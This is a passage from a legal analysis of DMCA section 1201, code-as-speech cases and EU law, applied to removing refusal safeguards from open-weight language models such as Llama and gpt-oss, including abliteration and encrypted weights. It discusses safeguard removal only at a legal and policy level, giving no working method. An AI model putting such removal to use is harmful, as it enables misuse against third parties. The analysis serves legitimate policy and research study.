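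The RIAA's threat combined contract with section 1201. SDMI had authorised people to attack its watermarks on certain terms, and the RIAA treated publication as outside those terms. A model developer could make a similar threat by arguing that its use policy authorises researchers to run and modify a model but not to remove its safeguards or help others do so.

On 26 April Felten told the workshop that his team was withdrawing the paper. Oppenheim then announced that SDMI had never intended to sue him, a claim that eWeek's *Sound and Fury* found hard to reconcile with the letter. In June Felten's team sued the RIAA, SDMI and others, asking a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The RIAA (2001) replied that neither it nor SDMI would sue over the papers named in the complaint, so there was nothing left for the court to decide.

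Felten's team presented its work at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington that August, as the Dutch trade paper Computable (2001) reported. The court dismissed the lawsuit in November, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2002) announced the following February that the researchers would not appeal, citing assurances from the government and the industry. No judge ever ruled on whether an academic paper can count as trafficking.

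In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a conference talk on the weak security of electronic books. The criminal charges concerned a program sold by his employer, Elcomsoft, that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books, not the talk. Sklyarov spent several weeks in jail, and prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. In December 2002 a jury acquitted Elcomsoft. The foreman told reporters that the jurors thought the program was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. A requirement of wilfulness can therefore protect a seller who makes an honest mistake.

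The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* observed that neither Felten's case nor Sklyarov's had settled what the statute means. The acquittal did not change that, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent.

### From encryption exports to *Green*

The idea that code is speech came from earlier disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as something close to a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal trial court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed 2–1 and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, but the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The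 government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is much weaker authority than people often suggest.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export the printed textbook chapter that contained code, but needed a licence to put the programs online. The court did not decide whether the licensing rules were unlawful or how much protection code receives, and sent the case back to the trial court.

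*Green v. Department of Justice* is the fullest recent court treatment of section 1201. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a textbook on security research that included code for bypassing security measures. The inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang wanted to sell a device for recording and editing protected video, and to publish its code. They sued in 2016, arguing that section 1201 was invalid as a whole and that the government could not apply it to their plans.

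The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the plaintiffs' own plans in December 2022 in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (available on FindLaw), an opinion by Judge David Tatel. Green lost because the government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that he could legally publish the book even if readers could piece together a circumvention tool from its code. He therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution and could not bring his claim.

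In Huang's case, the government accepted that code written for people to read is expressive, but the judges held that section 1201 regulates what code does. They saw nothing wrong with an official having to read a program to find out whether it breaks a lock. The Supreme Court had recently upheld an ordinance that treated signs differently depending on whether they advertised something elsewhere, which officials could discover only by reading the sign. Huang's claim failed easily under intermediate scrutiny. His device would have defeated the protection on almost any video that a modern television can display, and he had spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny instead.

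After Green and Huang dropped the claims about their own plans, the same court considered whether section 1201 was invalid as a whole. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Pillard (2024) rejected two arguments. The first was that the statute forbids too much protected speech. A law fails on that ground only if its unconstitutional applications are substantially out of proportion to its lawful ones, and most of what section 1201 covers, such as stealing films or bypassing the software lock on a car, is not speech. Judge Pillard compared trafficking in circumvention tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which is clearly different from reading the books.

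Green and Huang also argued that the exemptions granted every three years make a government official a censor, because people who need to circumvent must first ask permission. Pillard answered that the statute is more like a trespass law. It sometimes hinders a speaker, as trespass law can hinder a protester, but it doesn't require anyone to submit a message for approval.

Her opinion still allows a particular speaker to argue that section 1201 burdens their work too heavily, or that officials granted an exemption because they favored one group's message. A security researcher with a specific project and evidence of the burden would have a better chance than Huang, whose device was aimed at nearly all protected video.

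### Did the statute deter research?

Researchers who supported Felten's lawsuit gave sworn statements about what they had decided not to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation summarises these statements in *Felten v. RIAA*, its index of the court papers. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, had found severe flaws in HDCP, the video protection system that Huang's device would bypass, but would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States. Alan Cox, a leading Linux programmer in Britain, declined to help choose papers for a USENIX conference because he feared prosecution. Green later alleged that fear of liability had kept him from examining some devices and from disclosing some vulnerabilities.

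This evidence comes from people who wanted to defeat the statute, and it doesn't show how often researchers decided not to publish, since nobody can count papers that were never written. Ferguson's statement is still hard to dismiss because he named the system, had the results, and lost credit for the discovery by staying silent. However, another group of researchers published an attack on HDCP later in 2001, and no lawsuit seems to have followed, so the law delayed disclosure of the flaw but did not keep it secret.

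The RIAA replied that it had never intended to sue Felten, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the threat he perceived was not credible. A researcher who received a letter from the record industry's lawyer in April 2001 could not have known that. The industry's later promise not to sue covered only the papers in Felten's complaint and gave other researchers no assurance.

Publishers argue more persuasively that legal protection for digital locks increases speech overall, because owners would put fewer films and books online if anyone could sell tools for breaking the locks. The News/Media Alliance (2024), which represents news publishers, joined a brief arguing that section 1201 supports the First Amendment, and the Association of American Publishers (2024) welcomed Pillard's comparison with trespass. Pillard added that exemptions may reduce fear, since they tell people in advance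 what they may do, while fair use depends on a judge's view of the facts afterwards. These are good reasons for having the statute, but they do not show that researchers were wrong to worry, and they matter little for open-weight models because developers already give the weights away.

### Which releases a law could restrict

A report of results would be the hardest to ban. If Congress made it an offence to publish how often a model refuses before and after somebody removes its safeguards, it would punish people for what readers learn. Courts would apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike down the law, because the government could instead act against those who misuse altered models. Section 1201 does not cover such a report anyway, because a refusal rate is not a device.

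A paper that sets out a method is nearly as safe. In the Second Circuit's terms it is a recipe, because a reader has to understand it and act on it. Green's textbook went further by including working code, and the government still called it lawful. But that was one lawyer's answer about one book, and the trial judge had relied on the book's educational purpose. An author who printed a complete tool in an appendix and advertised the paper as a way to unlock models could not count on the same treatment.

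Technology has also weakened the distinction between instructions and a working tool. In a footnote to *Corley*, the judges noted that some early programs could turn English descriptions into code, and predicted that computers would carry out more and more instructions written for people. Coding assistants now do this routinely, so turning a clear description of a method into a tool may take only a few minutes. The judges thought the English description would remain protected, which seems right. Otherwise Congress could restrict almost any technical writing on the ground that a computer might act on it.

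First Amendment protection has an exception for instructions that help people commit crimes. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. A paper written for other researchers is very different from a manual published with that intent.

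The automated tool is the most vulnerable to legal restriction. People can use it without understanding how it works, it spreads as easily as DeCSS did, and a court could restrict it because of what it does. If *Corley* applied directly, the court would review the restriction under intermediate scrutiny, and the tool's maker would probably lose.

But *Corley* may not apply directly. Intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the interest in *Corley* qualified because the studios wanted to control access to their films regardless of content. The usual reason for banning safeguard removal is that the altered model will write things the original refuses to write. A challenger would argue that the government is trying to keep people from reading certain text, such as a bomb recipe or a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty, and that strict scrutiny should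 therefore apply. The government could reply that it is concerned with what the model does, such as helping to break into a hospital's computers. That reply is much more convincing for a model that can carry out an attack by itself than for one that only answers questions. None of the section 1201 cases resolves whether such a ban targets expression, and that question would probably decide the outcome.

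An altered model has a weaker claim to be speech than the code of a tool that removes safeguards. The Second Circuit treated code as speech because people can read it and learn from it, and it noted that experienced programmers can read even ones and zeros. Nobody can read 8 billion weights that way, although researchers do extract some meaning from them. People who download the model may have their own right to receive its output, but courts have barely begun to consider that. A law that copied section 1201's ban on trafficking in circumvention tools would not cover an altered model, because the model is like a decrypted film rather than a tool for decrypting one. A legislature that wanted to ban altered models would have to name them separately.

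A narrower law would have a better chance of being upheld. It could exempt reports and papers and apply only to people who distribute working tools or altered models. For links, and perhaps for hosts, it could include Kaplan's requirement of knowledge and purpose, which would protect a scholar who cites a tool in order to criticise it. It could also let researchers share tools with colleagues and with people checking their results, as the encryption exception does.

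Limiting the law to models with proven dangerous abilities would also help. Even gpt-oss without its refusals added little to existing risks in OpenAI's own test, so a ban on every small model would restrict a great deal of harmless use for little gain in safety. Intermediate scrutiny forbids that sort of excess. But listing dangerous subjects, such as nerve agents, would make the law look more like a restriction on content. The drafters would then have to either accept strict scrutiny and rely on how compelling the government's interest is, or define the danger by what a model can do rather than by subject.

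A law requiring researchers to get a licensing board's approval before publishing a method would be the riskiest design. It would resemble the export rules that the panel majority in *Bernstein* rejected, and it would differ from section 1201, which survived in *Green* because it did not require anyone to submit their words for approval.

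## Whether altering a downloaded model counts as circumvention

Section 1201 bans the act of circumvention only for a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model on their own disk therefore violates that ban only if copyright protects some work in the model or reachable through it, the safeguard controls access to that work, and the person gets past the safeguard without the copyright owner's authority. Some judges also require a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement.

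No known court decision applies these requirements to a language model. The closest appellate decisions are about a printer, a garage door opener and an online game. They suggest that altering an ordinary open-weight model is not circumvention, but altering one with encrypted weights could be.

### What the definitions require

Getting past the safeguard is the easiest element to prove. The statute, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, defines circumventing a measure to include acts that "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it, and abliteration removes refusals in the ordinary sense of "remove."

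The definition of an access control is stricter. The measure must require a person to apply information, or a process or treatment, with the owner's authority to gain access to the work. Someone who types a password applies information, and a licensed DVD player applies a process when it decrypts a disc. Judges have read "effectively" to require only some degree of control, because a law that covered only unbreakable measures would help only owners who didn't need it. A defendant therefore could not escape liability by showing that anyone can remove Llama's refusals in ten minutes.

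Section 1201 also requires that the measure protect a copyrighted work. Model weights may well fall outside copyright in the United States. If they do, section 1201 does not cover a measure that protects only the weights, however effective it is. The other elements matter only if a court decides that copyright protects weights, or if the developer can point to another copyrighted work that the measure protects, such as the text the model writes.

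### Lexmark's printers

Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to businesses that agreed to use each one once and return it. A chip on the cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not print if the code was wrong. Static Control Components sold a chip that supplied the right code, so that other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark sued, claiming that the exchange controlled access to two copyrighted programs. One operated the printer, and the other estimated how much toner was left. (The toner program was so small that the names of the two companies would have taken up more memory.)

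In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), the Sixth Circuit rejected Lexmark's argument, which the trial judge had accepted, that "access" includes the ability to use a program. Lexmark had not encrypted the program that operated the printer, so anyone who bought a printer could read the code from its memory and copy it. Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that nobody would say a lock on the back door controls access to a house whose front door has no lock.

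A person who downloads Llama can likewise read every number in the weights file, copy the file and load it into other software, and the model's refusals do not hinder any of this. If the weights are the protected work, trained refusal does not control access to them. Lexmark had a better argument than a model developer would have, because its code exchange could at least stop the printer from working, whereas a model with its safeguards intact runs normally and answers most requests.

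A developer could follow Lexmark's approach more closely by supplying a program that checks the weights and will not run an altered copy. But this would not help the developer much while the weights remained readable, because users could run them in a different program.

### Garage doors, game bots and the link to infringement

Two other appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement. Chamberlain made garage door openers that responded to a constantly changing signal. When Skylink sold a universal remote control that opened the same doors, Chamberlain sued, claiming that the signal controlled access to a copyrighted program inside the opener. In 2004 the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink. It held that section 1201 covers only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects, and opening one's own garage does not infringe copyright.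 The judges feared that without this limit, a burglar who disabled the alarm of a house with books in it would violate copyright law as well as criminal law.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. After Blizzard introduced software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect their users, MDY changed Glider to evade it. The court held MDY liable under section 1201 even though Glider users did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. It noted that Congress had mentioned the rights of copyright owners in the ban on tools for defeating copy controls, but not in the provisions on access controls. The court concluded that Congress had created a separate right to stop people from getting past access controls.

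The disagreement matters most for models whose licences allow alteration. Someone who removes the safeguards from gpt-oss under its Apache 2.0 licence does not infringe, so a claim based on *Chamberlain* would fail even if the model's refusals counted as an access control. If Llama 4's ban on removing safety measures is only a contractual promise, a court following *Chamberlain* would probably find no link to infringement either. The harm most people worry about, such as a model explaining how to make a poison, does not connect the alteration to infringement because it is not a harm to copyright.

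*MDY* is the more important precedent for developers because it binds federal trial courts in California, where Meta, Google and OpenAI are based. The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and has to follow other circuits' law on copyright, so its interpretation binds few judges.

The two courts also disagree about what the owner must have authorised. In *Chamberlain*, the owner had to show that customers lacked permission to access the program. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit agreed with the Second Circuit's decision in the DVD case and asked whether the owner had permitted the circumvention itself. Meta permits people to use Llama 4 but forbids them to remove its safety measures, so a Llama user has the permission required under *Chamberlain* but not under *MDY*.

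A gpt-oss user probably has both, since Apache 2.0 lets anyone prepare derivative works. Anyone who distributes software under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, another open-source licence, gives up any legal power to forbid circumvention. Apache 2.0 has no such clause, but its permission to change the weights seems to include changes that stop a model refusing.

### Could refusal guard what the model would write?

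The court divided World of Warcraft into three parts: the code on the player's disk, the more than 400,000 individual images and sounds stored there, and the live experience of moving through the game's world and meeting other players. Blizzard won only on the live experience, because it existed only while the player was connected to Blizzard's servers, and Warden could block that connection. Warden did not control access to the code, which players had as soon as they installed the game, or to the images and sounds, which players could open with other software.

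A developer could make a serious argument that the safeguard protects what the model can express, while conceding that anyone can read the weights. *Lexmark* gives this argument some support. The Sixth Circuit distinguished a printer program, which only moves paper and runs motors, from the code on a DVD or in a video game, which produces pictures and sound that copyright also protects. A language model produces text, so it seems closer to the game than to the printer program. Refusal also resembles Warden, which checked a player's computer for forbidden programs before letting the player in. The Ninth Circuit accepted that check as a "process", and a model trained to refuse arguably checks each request and answers only the acceptable ones.

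The comparison with Blizzard's game fails mainly because the model's developer cannot identify a copyrighted work that the safeguards protect. Blizzard's artists drew the monsters and designed the world, and copyright can cover a game's display even though the player's choices partly determine what appears. The answer that a model refuses to give does not exist until the altered model generates it, and US copyright requires a human author. If the altered model reproduces a memorised passage from a novel, that passage has a human author, but the author probably never authorised Meta to control access to it.

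Trained refusal also fits the definition of an access control poorly. Warden admitted anyone who was not running a bot, so there was an authorised way into the game. Meta offers no password, payment or check that would entitle a Llama user to an answer the model refuses to give. A model trained to discuss hazardous chemistry only after the user entered a code would come closer to the definition, because the user would have to apply information, but its answers would still have no human author.

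The defendant has a weaker argument based on the difference between a server and a disk. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer, so a defendant could argue that the user already has everything the model might write, just as players already had the monster's roar on their disks. But players could hear the roar without encountering Warden, whereas someone who runs unaltered weights in another program will usually meet the same refusals. A judge who thought the answers were protected works might therefore side with the developer.

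The claim would probably fail even in California. The Copyright Office considered a related question in 2024 and concluded, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, that using prompts to get past the guardrails of hosted AI systems did not by itself violate section 1201.

Blizzard also lost its claim that Warden was a copy control, because Warden didn't stop anyone from copying the game. Trained refusal doesn't stop anyone from copying weights either. However, developers train some models not to recite song lyrics or long passages from books, which restricts copying of other people's works. An access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority, but the definition of a copy control has no such requirement. A music publisher might therefore have a better claim against a removal tool than the model's developer would. The publisher would have to show that the tool's maker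 designed or marketed it mainly to make models recite lyrics, or that the tool had little other use. That could be difficult, because people seem to want these tools for other reasons.

### Plain, gated and encrypted weights

A developer releasing a model can post the weights for anyone to download, put them behind a form, or encrypt them.

If a developer posts a model's weights openly, a person who removes the safeguards circumvents nothing, under the reasoning in *Lexmark* and *MDY*. Training the model to refuse more firmly would not change this, because it would make the safeguards harder to remove without restricting the user's access to the weights.

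Many developers require people to fill in a form before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, a developer can make people log in, share their contact details and accept a licence, and can approve each request by hand. This gate is plausibly an access control. A Senate committee report quoted in *MDY* gave a password as an example of one, and compared a tool for defeating a password to a tool for breaking into houses. Someone who hacked the gate to get the files would probably be circumventing it, if copyright protects the files.

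But a user who fills in the form honestly, downloads the model and then removes its safeguards does not get past the gate unlawfully, because the developer gave them access. Sutton's comparison also applies here, since he wrote that a lock does not control access to a house once the buyer has the key. The user may have broken the licence they accepted, which would be a matter for contract law.

Using someone else's valid password is harder to classify. A federal judge in New York held in 2004 that it is not circumvention, and a judge in California disagreed in 2010. A person who downloads an ungated copy of the same weights has not bypassed any measure, though whoever uploaded that copy may have infringed copyright.

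The analysis changes if the developer encrypts the weights. A developer could distribute weights that a processor decrypts only inside a sealed part of the chip, so that the computer's owner can run the model but cannot read or edit them. To remove the safeguards by editing the weights, a user would first have to extract and decrypt them. The statute lists decrypting a work without authority as an example of circumvention, so the violation would be complete before the user made any edits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supports legal protection for AI researchers, warned that section 1201 probably still bars people from breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

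The developer would still need a protected work behind the encryption, and might try to supply one by putting a copyrighted program or manual in the same package as the weights. A court might not accept this. In *Lexmark*, the judges quoted the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg's testimony that the access provisions do not cover locks on things like printer cartridges and garage doors, because these are not copyrighted works. But the statute has no express rule for a package that mixes protected and unprotected material, so a researcher who decrypted one would be taking a risk.

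Section 1201 therefore gives developers some reason to encrypt the weights, even weakly, but no reason to make refusals more durable. This incentive is poor for safety. Encryption would hinder hobbyists, but it would also hinder the independent teams that test how quickly supposedly tamper-resistant models fail, and could put them at legal risk. If a decrypted copy leaked, it would spread as easily as any other model.

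Developers have a commercial reason not to encrypt their models. People choose open weights because they can adapt them and run them on their own hardware, and a model that nobody can change is no longer open-weight in the usual sense. An encrypted model would also have to compete with Qwen and gpt-oss, which have neither encryption nor the restrictions it would impose.

### The permanent exceptions

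A researcher who alters unencrypted weights probably needs no exception, because there is no access control to circumvent. The exceptions matter for encrypted models, and for anyone who wants a defence in case a court treats a model's refusals as an access control. For example, a university researcher who has lawfully obtained an encrypted model might need an exception to remove its safeguards and compare its refusal rates before and after.

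Subsection (f) permits reverse engineering of a computer program solely to find out what another, independently created program needs in order to work with it. The person must have a lawful right to use the copy, the information must not already be readily available to them, and the reverse engineering must not infringe copyright. The researcher does not qualify because measuring refusals has nothing to do with making programs work together. An engineer who decrypted the model so that it could run with different software would have a better case if a court regarded the model as a program. The engineer could also share the method for that purpose, but could not use the exception to justify removing safeguards.

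The engineer could still face legal trouble after meeting these conditions. Jeweler (2004) noted in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* that courts have enforced contracts forbidding reverse engineering even where copyright law would allow it, and that section 1201 can prohibit reverse engineering that copyright law treats as fair use.

Subsection (g), on encryption research, does not help the university researcher either, because it covers breaking encryption only to study the encryption itself.

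The exception for security testing in subsection (j) looks more promising. It covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator. Researchers who own the computer can give that authorisation themselves. But in the DVD case, Judge Kaplan rejected this defence partly because the film studios had not authorised the defendants' activities, which suggests owning the computer may not be enough.

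The researcher would also have to show that a model's tendency to answer harmful requests is a security flaw. That is plausible if the test is whether an attacker could use the model to break into the university's network, but much less plausible if the test is whether the model produces racist jokes or bad medical advice.

A court must then consider what the researcher did with the results. It helps if the researcher used them only to protect the computer's owner or operator, or gave them directly to its developer, and did not handle them in a way that helped others infringe copyright or break the law. A confidential report to the model's developer fits these criteria reasonably well, although the statute refers to the developer of the computer or system and Congress did not have models in mind. An academic paper fits less well, and uploading the altered model would be hard to defend.

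Subsection (j) also permits people to distribute tools made solely for security testing, provided that the tools do not "otherwise" violate the trafficking ban. Since this permission is supposed to be an exception to that same ban, its scope is unclear.

Government contractors may be in a better position, because subsection (e) exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security and intelligence work by federal, state and local government employees and contractors. A university laboratory could rely on this exemption if a federal agency hired it to test altered models, but not if it ran the same tests on its own initiative. None of the permanent exceptions specifically covers AI safety research.

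### The European rule

European law ties the protection of digital locks more closely to copyright. Article 6 of the EU Copyright Directive of 2001 requires member states to prohibit anyone from circumventing effective technological measures when they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. It defines those measures as technology designed, in normal operation, to prevent or restrict acts not authorised by the holder of copyright or a related right, including the EU's separate database right.

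The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 6 in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014). Nintendo's consoles checked each game for a code and would not run games without it. PC Box, an Italian company, sold devices that got past the check. Nintendo argued that customers used the devices to play pirated games. PC Box replied that the devices let people run independent software, such as music and film players, and that Nintendo wanted to keep such software off its consoles.

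The court held that a measure can qualify even when part of it is in the console and part in the game. But the law protects a measure only if it aims to prevent acts that infringe the owner's rights and goes no further than that aim requires. National judges must consider whether another measure would have interfered less with lawful uses, what it would have cost, and how well it would have worked. They must also consider how people actually use the device that defeats the measure. The Milan court that had referred the case ruled for Nintendo in 2015.

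Trained refusal probably fails the European test more clearly than the American one. Meta trains Llama to refuse so that people will not get harmful answers, and an answer about nerve agents does not infringe Meta's copyright. A European court would not need to choose between *Chamberlain* and *MDY*, because the European definition requires a connection to a copyright owner's rights. Encryption of the weights could qualify, since it prevents copying, but only if copyright or the database right covers the weights. The developer would also have to defend the encryption as proportionate, and a defendant could produce evidence that most people used the decryption tool for research or to run the model on other hardware.

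A different rule applies if the protected work is purely a computer program. The EU's directive on computer programs requires remedies only against people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, something whose sole intended purpose is to help remove or circumvent a program's technical protection without permission. It does not prohibit circumvention itself. A general tool for editing models would rarely meet the sole-purpose condition. The Court of Justice applied Article 6 in *Nintendo* because video games also contain pictures and sound. A developer relying on Article 6 would have to identify something comparable in a language model.

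Article 6 also requires member states to ensure that digital locks do not prevent people from using certain copyright exceptions, including one for scientific research. But that requirement does not cover works that people can obtain online on agreed contractual terms, at a time and place of their choosing. A model offered for download under a licence fits that description, so a European researcher who encountered encrypted weights might not be able to rely on that protection.

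## The security research exemption and the three-year rulemaking

An American researcher who needs to break a digital lock but fits none of section 1201's permanent exceptions can ask the government for a temporary one. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which kinds of circumvention to allow until the next round. Security researchers won a narrow exemption this way in 2006 and a general one in 2015.

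The general exemption matters directly only for encrypted models, since a person who alters ordinary open weights probably breaks no access control. It could also serve as a precedent. If Congress banned tools for removing safeguards, it would need some way to exempt legitimate research, and it might well copy the existing rulemaking procedure.

### How the rulemaking works

Congress created the rulemaking in 1998 as a "fail-safe", in case the ban on circumvention kept people from using works lawfully. The Copyright Office, a department of the Library of Congress led by the Register of Copyrights, runs the rulemaking.

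Each round of the rulemaking begins with petitions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), someone seeking a new exemption need only briefly describe the works they want to access, the devices involved, their purpose, and what prevents access. The Office sorts the petitions into classes and publishes a notice inviting comments on each. Supporters must first present their whole case, with evidence. Opponents then respond, and supporters may reply but may not add new evidence. Public hearings, now held online, address points the written comments left unclear.

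The Register must next consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, but does not have to take its advice. In 2024 NTIA wanted an exemption for repairing all commercial and industrial equipment, but the final rule covered only machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants. The Register then sends the Librarian a written recommendation with draft wording, and the Librarian issues the rule.

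The 2024 round took almost seventeen months. According to the Federal Register (2024), the Office received 11 petitions for new or wider exemptions and about 50 submissions on its proposals, and heard from 41 people representing 19 groups. The 2015 round drew far more submissions, about 40,000.

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the exemption. They must show that two things are more likely than not: that the use they have in mind does not infringe copyright, and that the ban is hindering it or will do so in the next three years. Researchers usually rely on fair use for the first point. The Register and the Librarian then weigh five factors:

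- the availability of copyrighted works for use;
- their availability for nonprofit archives, preservation and education;
- the effect of the ban on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- the effect of circumvention on the market for the works or their value;
- anything else the Librarian considers appropriate.

None of the first four concerns public safety, so arguments about dangerous cars or medical devices have to come in under the fifth.

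An exemption must apply to a "particular class" of works, which officials can narrow by user or purpose. Anyone who meets the exemption's conditions may rely on it without registering or asking for approval.

Each exemption expires after three years. Supporters once had to prove their case from scratch each time, but in the 2018 round the Copyright Office introduced a quicker renewal. A petitioner now writes a paragraph or two on why people still need the exemption and swears that nothing material has changed. An opponent can force a full review only with evidence, not speculation, that the old record is no longer reliable, such as a new court decision or a new way of selling the works.

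The quicker procedure has made renewal almost routine, but someone still has to petition for it. In 2023 nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let players with physical disabilities connect alternative controllers to video games, and it ended the following year.

### From music CDs to almost any software

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-restriction software on the buyer's Windows computer and hid it in a way that could also hide viruses. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Edward Felten at Princeton, had found security holes in the software but spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing. Felten had good reason for caution after the threats over his watermark paper in 2001. Another researcher, Mark Russinovich, exposed the hidden software first.

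Felten and Halderman asked for an exemption, and in November 2006 the Librarian of Congress allowed people to get past the locks on music CDs to test, investigate or correct security flaws that those locks created or exploited. Sony BMG had recalled the most notorious of these discs a year earlier.

Halderman asked for a broader exemption in the next round, but in 2010 the Librarian granted one only for video games on personal computers, because the evidence concerned copy protection in games. Researchers had to use what they learned primarily to protect computer owners, and handle it in a way that did not help anyone infringe copyright or break the law. The exemption for CDs ended in the same round, and the one for games ended in 2012. Security researchers then had no temporary exemption until the next round.

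The 2015 exemption was the first to cover computer programs in general, but only on voting machines, motorised land vehicles, devices designed mainly for consumers, and implantable medical devices not being used for patient care. For everything except voting machines, researchers had to wait a year so that other government agencies could prepare, which left two years of the three-year exemption.

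In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices. The new text also let researchers test computers and networks they did not own if the owner or operator gave permission, and it no longer required the testing environment to be "controlled". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) records that the Justice Department's computer crime section sent an unsolicited letter supporting many of the proposed changes. Prosecutors were well placed to judge whether wider permission would help criminals, so their support answered a common objection from manufacturers.

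Until 2021, the exemption still applied only if the circumvention broke no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who broke an unrelated rule, or misread a disputed part of that Act, would also lose the exemption and face a second claim under section 1201. The 2021 text replaced this condition with a warning that qualifying for the exemption is no defence under other laws. Researchers who break another law can still be liable under it, but they no longer lose the exemption as a result.

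### What the current text requires

*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the current exemption runs until October 2027 and that the Office intends to renew it. A university researcher might want to use the exemption to decrypt a model's weights, remove the safeguards and measure how often the model then refuses requests.

The exemption covers "computer programs", and it is unclear whether weights are a program or just data that a program reads. To use the exemption, a researcher would have to argue that they are a program, though a defendant in a copyright case would usually want to argue the opposite.

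The researcher must work on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", or on somebody else's computer or network with the permission of its owner or operator. A laptop with a legitimately downloaded model seems to qualify, but work on a model on a company's servers would require the company's permission.

The circumvention must be "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research". Someone who wants to study the model and also keep an unrestricted copy for personal use does not meet this requirement. The regulation defines the research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". One issue in the AI petition that the Librarian refused in 2024 was whether a model's tendency to answer harmful requests is such a flaw.

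Testing must take place "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". AI researchers can easily meet this condition by running the altered model on a machine with no network connection. The word "designed" puts the emphasis on the precautions rather than on whether they all worked.

The next condition is harder to apply to model research. The researcher must use the results "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of devices on which the program runs, or of the people who use those devices. That wording fits a car or a pacemaker, whose flaws endanger the driver or the patient. But the likely victim of an altered model is someone who has never used it, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with it. A sympathetic judge might read the wording broadly enough to cover such victims, but its drafters plainly had a different kind of danger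 in mind.

Finally, the researcher must not use or keep the results in a way that "facilitates copyright infringement". Publishing refusal rates would not facilitate infringement, but uploading the decrypted model probably would if copyright protects the weights, because anyone could then copy them.

The exemption does not require researchers to warn the manufacturer or wait for a fix before they publish. Many do so anyway, by professional custom.

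### Permission to act, but not to share the tool

Temporary exemptions apply only to the act of circumvention. Congress gave the Librarian no power to create exceptions to the trafficking bans, and it barred anyone from using a temporary exemption as a defence to a trafficking claim.

Suppose the university researcher qualifies for the exemption, writes a program to decrypt the model, and publishes results that another team wants to check. Sending that team the program may count as providing a circumvention tool, even though both teams are allowed to decrypt the model. The security research exemption does not allow this kind of sharing, although the permanent exception for encryption research does. The second team's safest course is to write its own program.

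The ban also covers anyone who "manufactures" a circumvention tool. Read strictly, it would apply to a researcher who wrote the program for private use. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would make most exemptions useless to anyone who couldn't find a ready-made tool.

It is also unclear whether researchers can legally hire help, because the ban extends to circumvention services. Zambrano Ramos (2024), in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, an article for NTIA, lists the unclear position of third-party assistance among the agency's main concerns. A wealthy laboratory can employ its own engineers, but a social scientist who wants to know how a model behaves without its safeguards may have to ask an outsider who has no clear right to help.

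Copyright owners can reasonably reply that a tool works for anyone who has it, whatever exemption its author relied on, so a general permission to distribute tools would largely undo the ban. The same is true of tools for removing safeguards. But the objection is weak against sharing among researchers who each qualify for an exemption, and Congress could permit such sharing without permitting public release.

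### Would the process suit AI?

The rulemaking's best feature is its public record. Manufacturers who predict disaster have to submit evidence that researchers can see and answer, and officials can compare the predictions with events in later rounds. The 2015 device list was probably too cautious, but it gave officials a limited trial before they opened the exemption to all software in 2018. AI policy could use more of this openness, since claims about the danger of altered models often rest on tests that outsiders cannot examine. Other agencies also take part in the process, and for AI those could include agencies with expertise in biological weapons or computer intrusion.

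The three-year timetable is poorly suited to AI research. The last round closed to new petitions on 25 August 2023. A researcher who realised they needed an exemption that September, two months after Meta released Llama 2, had to wait until June 2026 to ask for one and until October 2027 for it to take effect. Developers release several generations of models in that time. A legislature could fix this fairly easily by accepting petitions at any time and letting exemptions last until someone shows a reason to end them.

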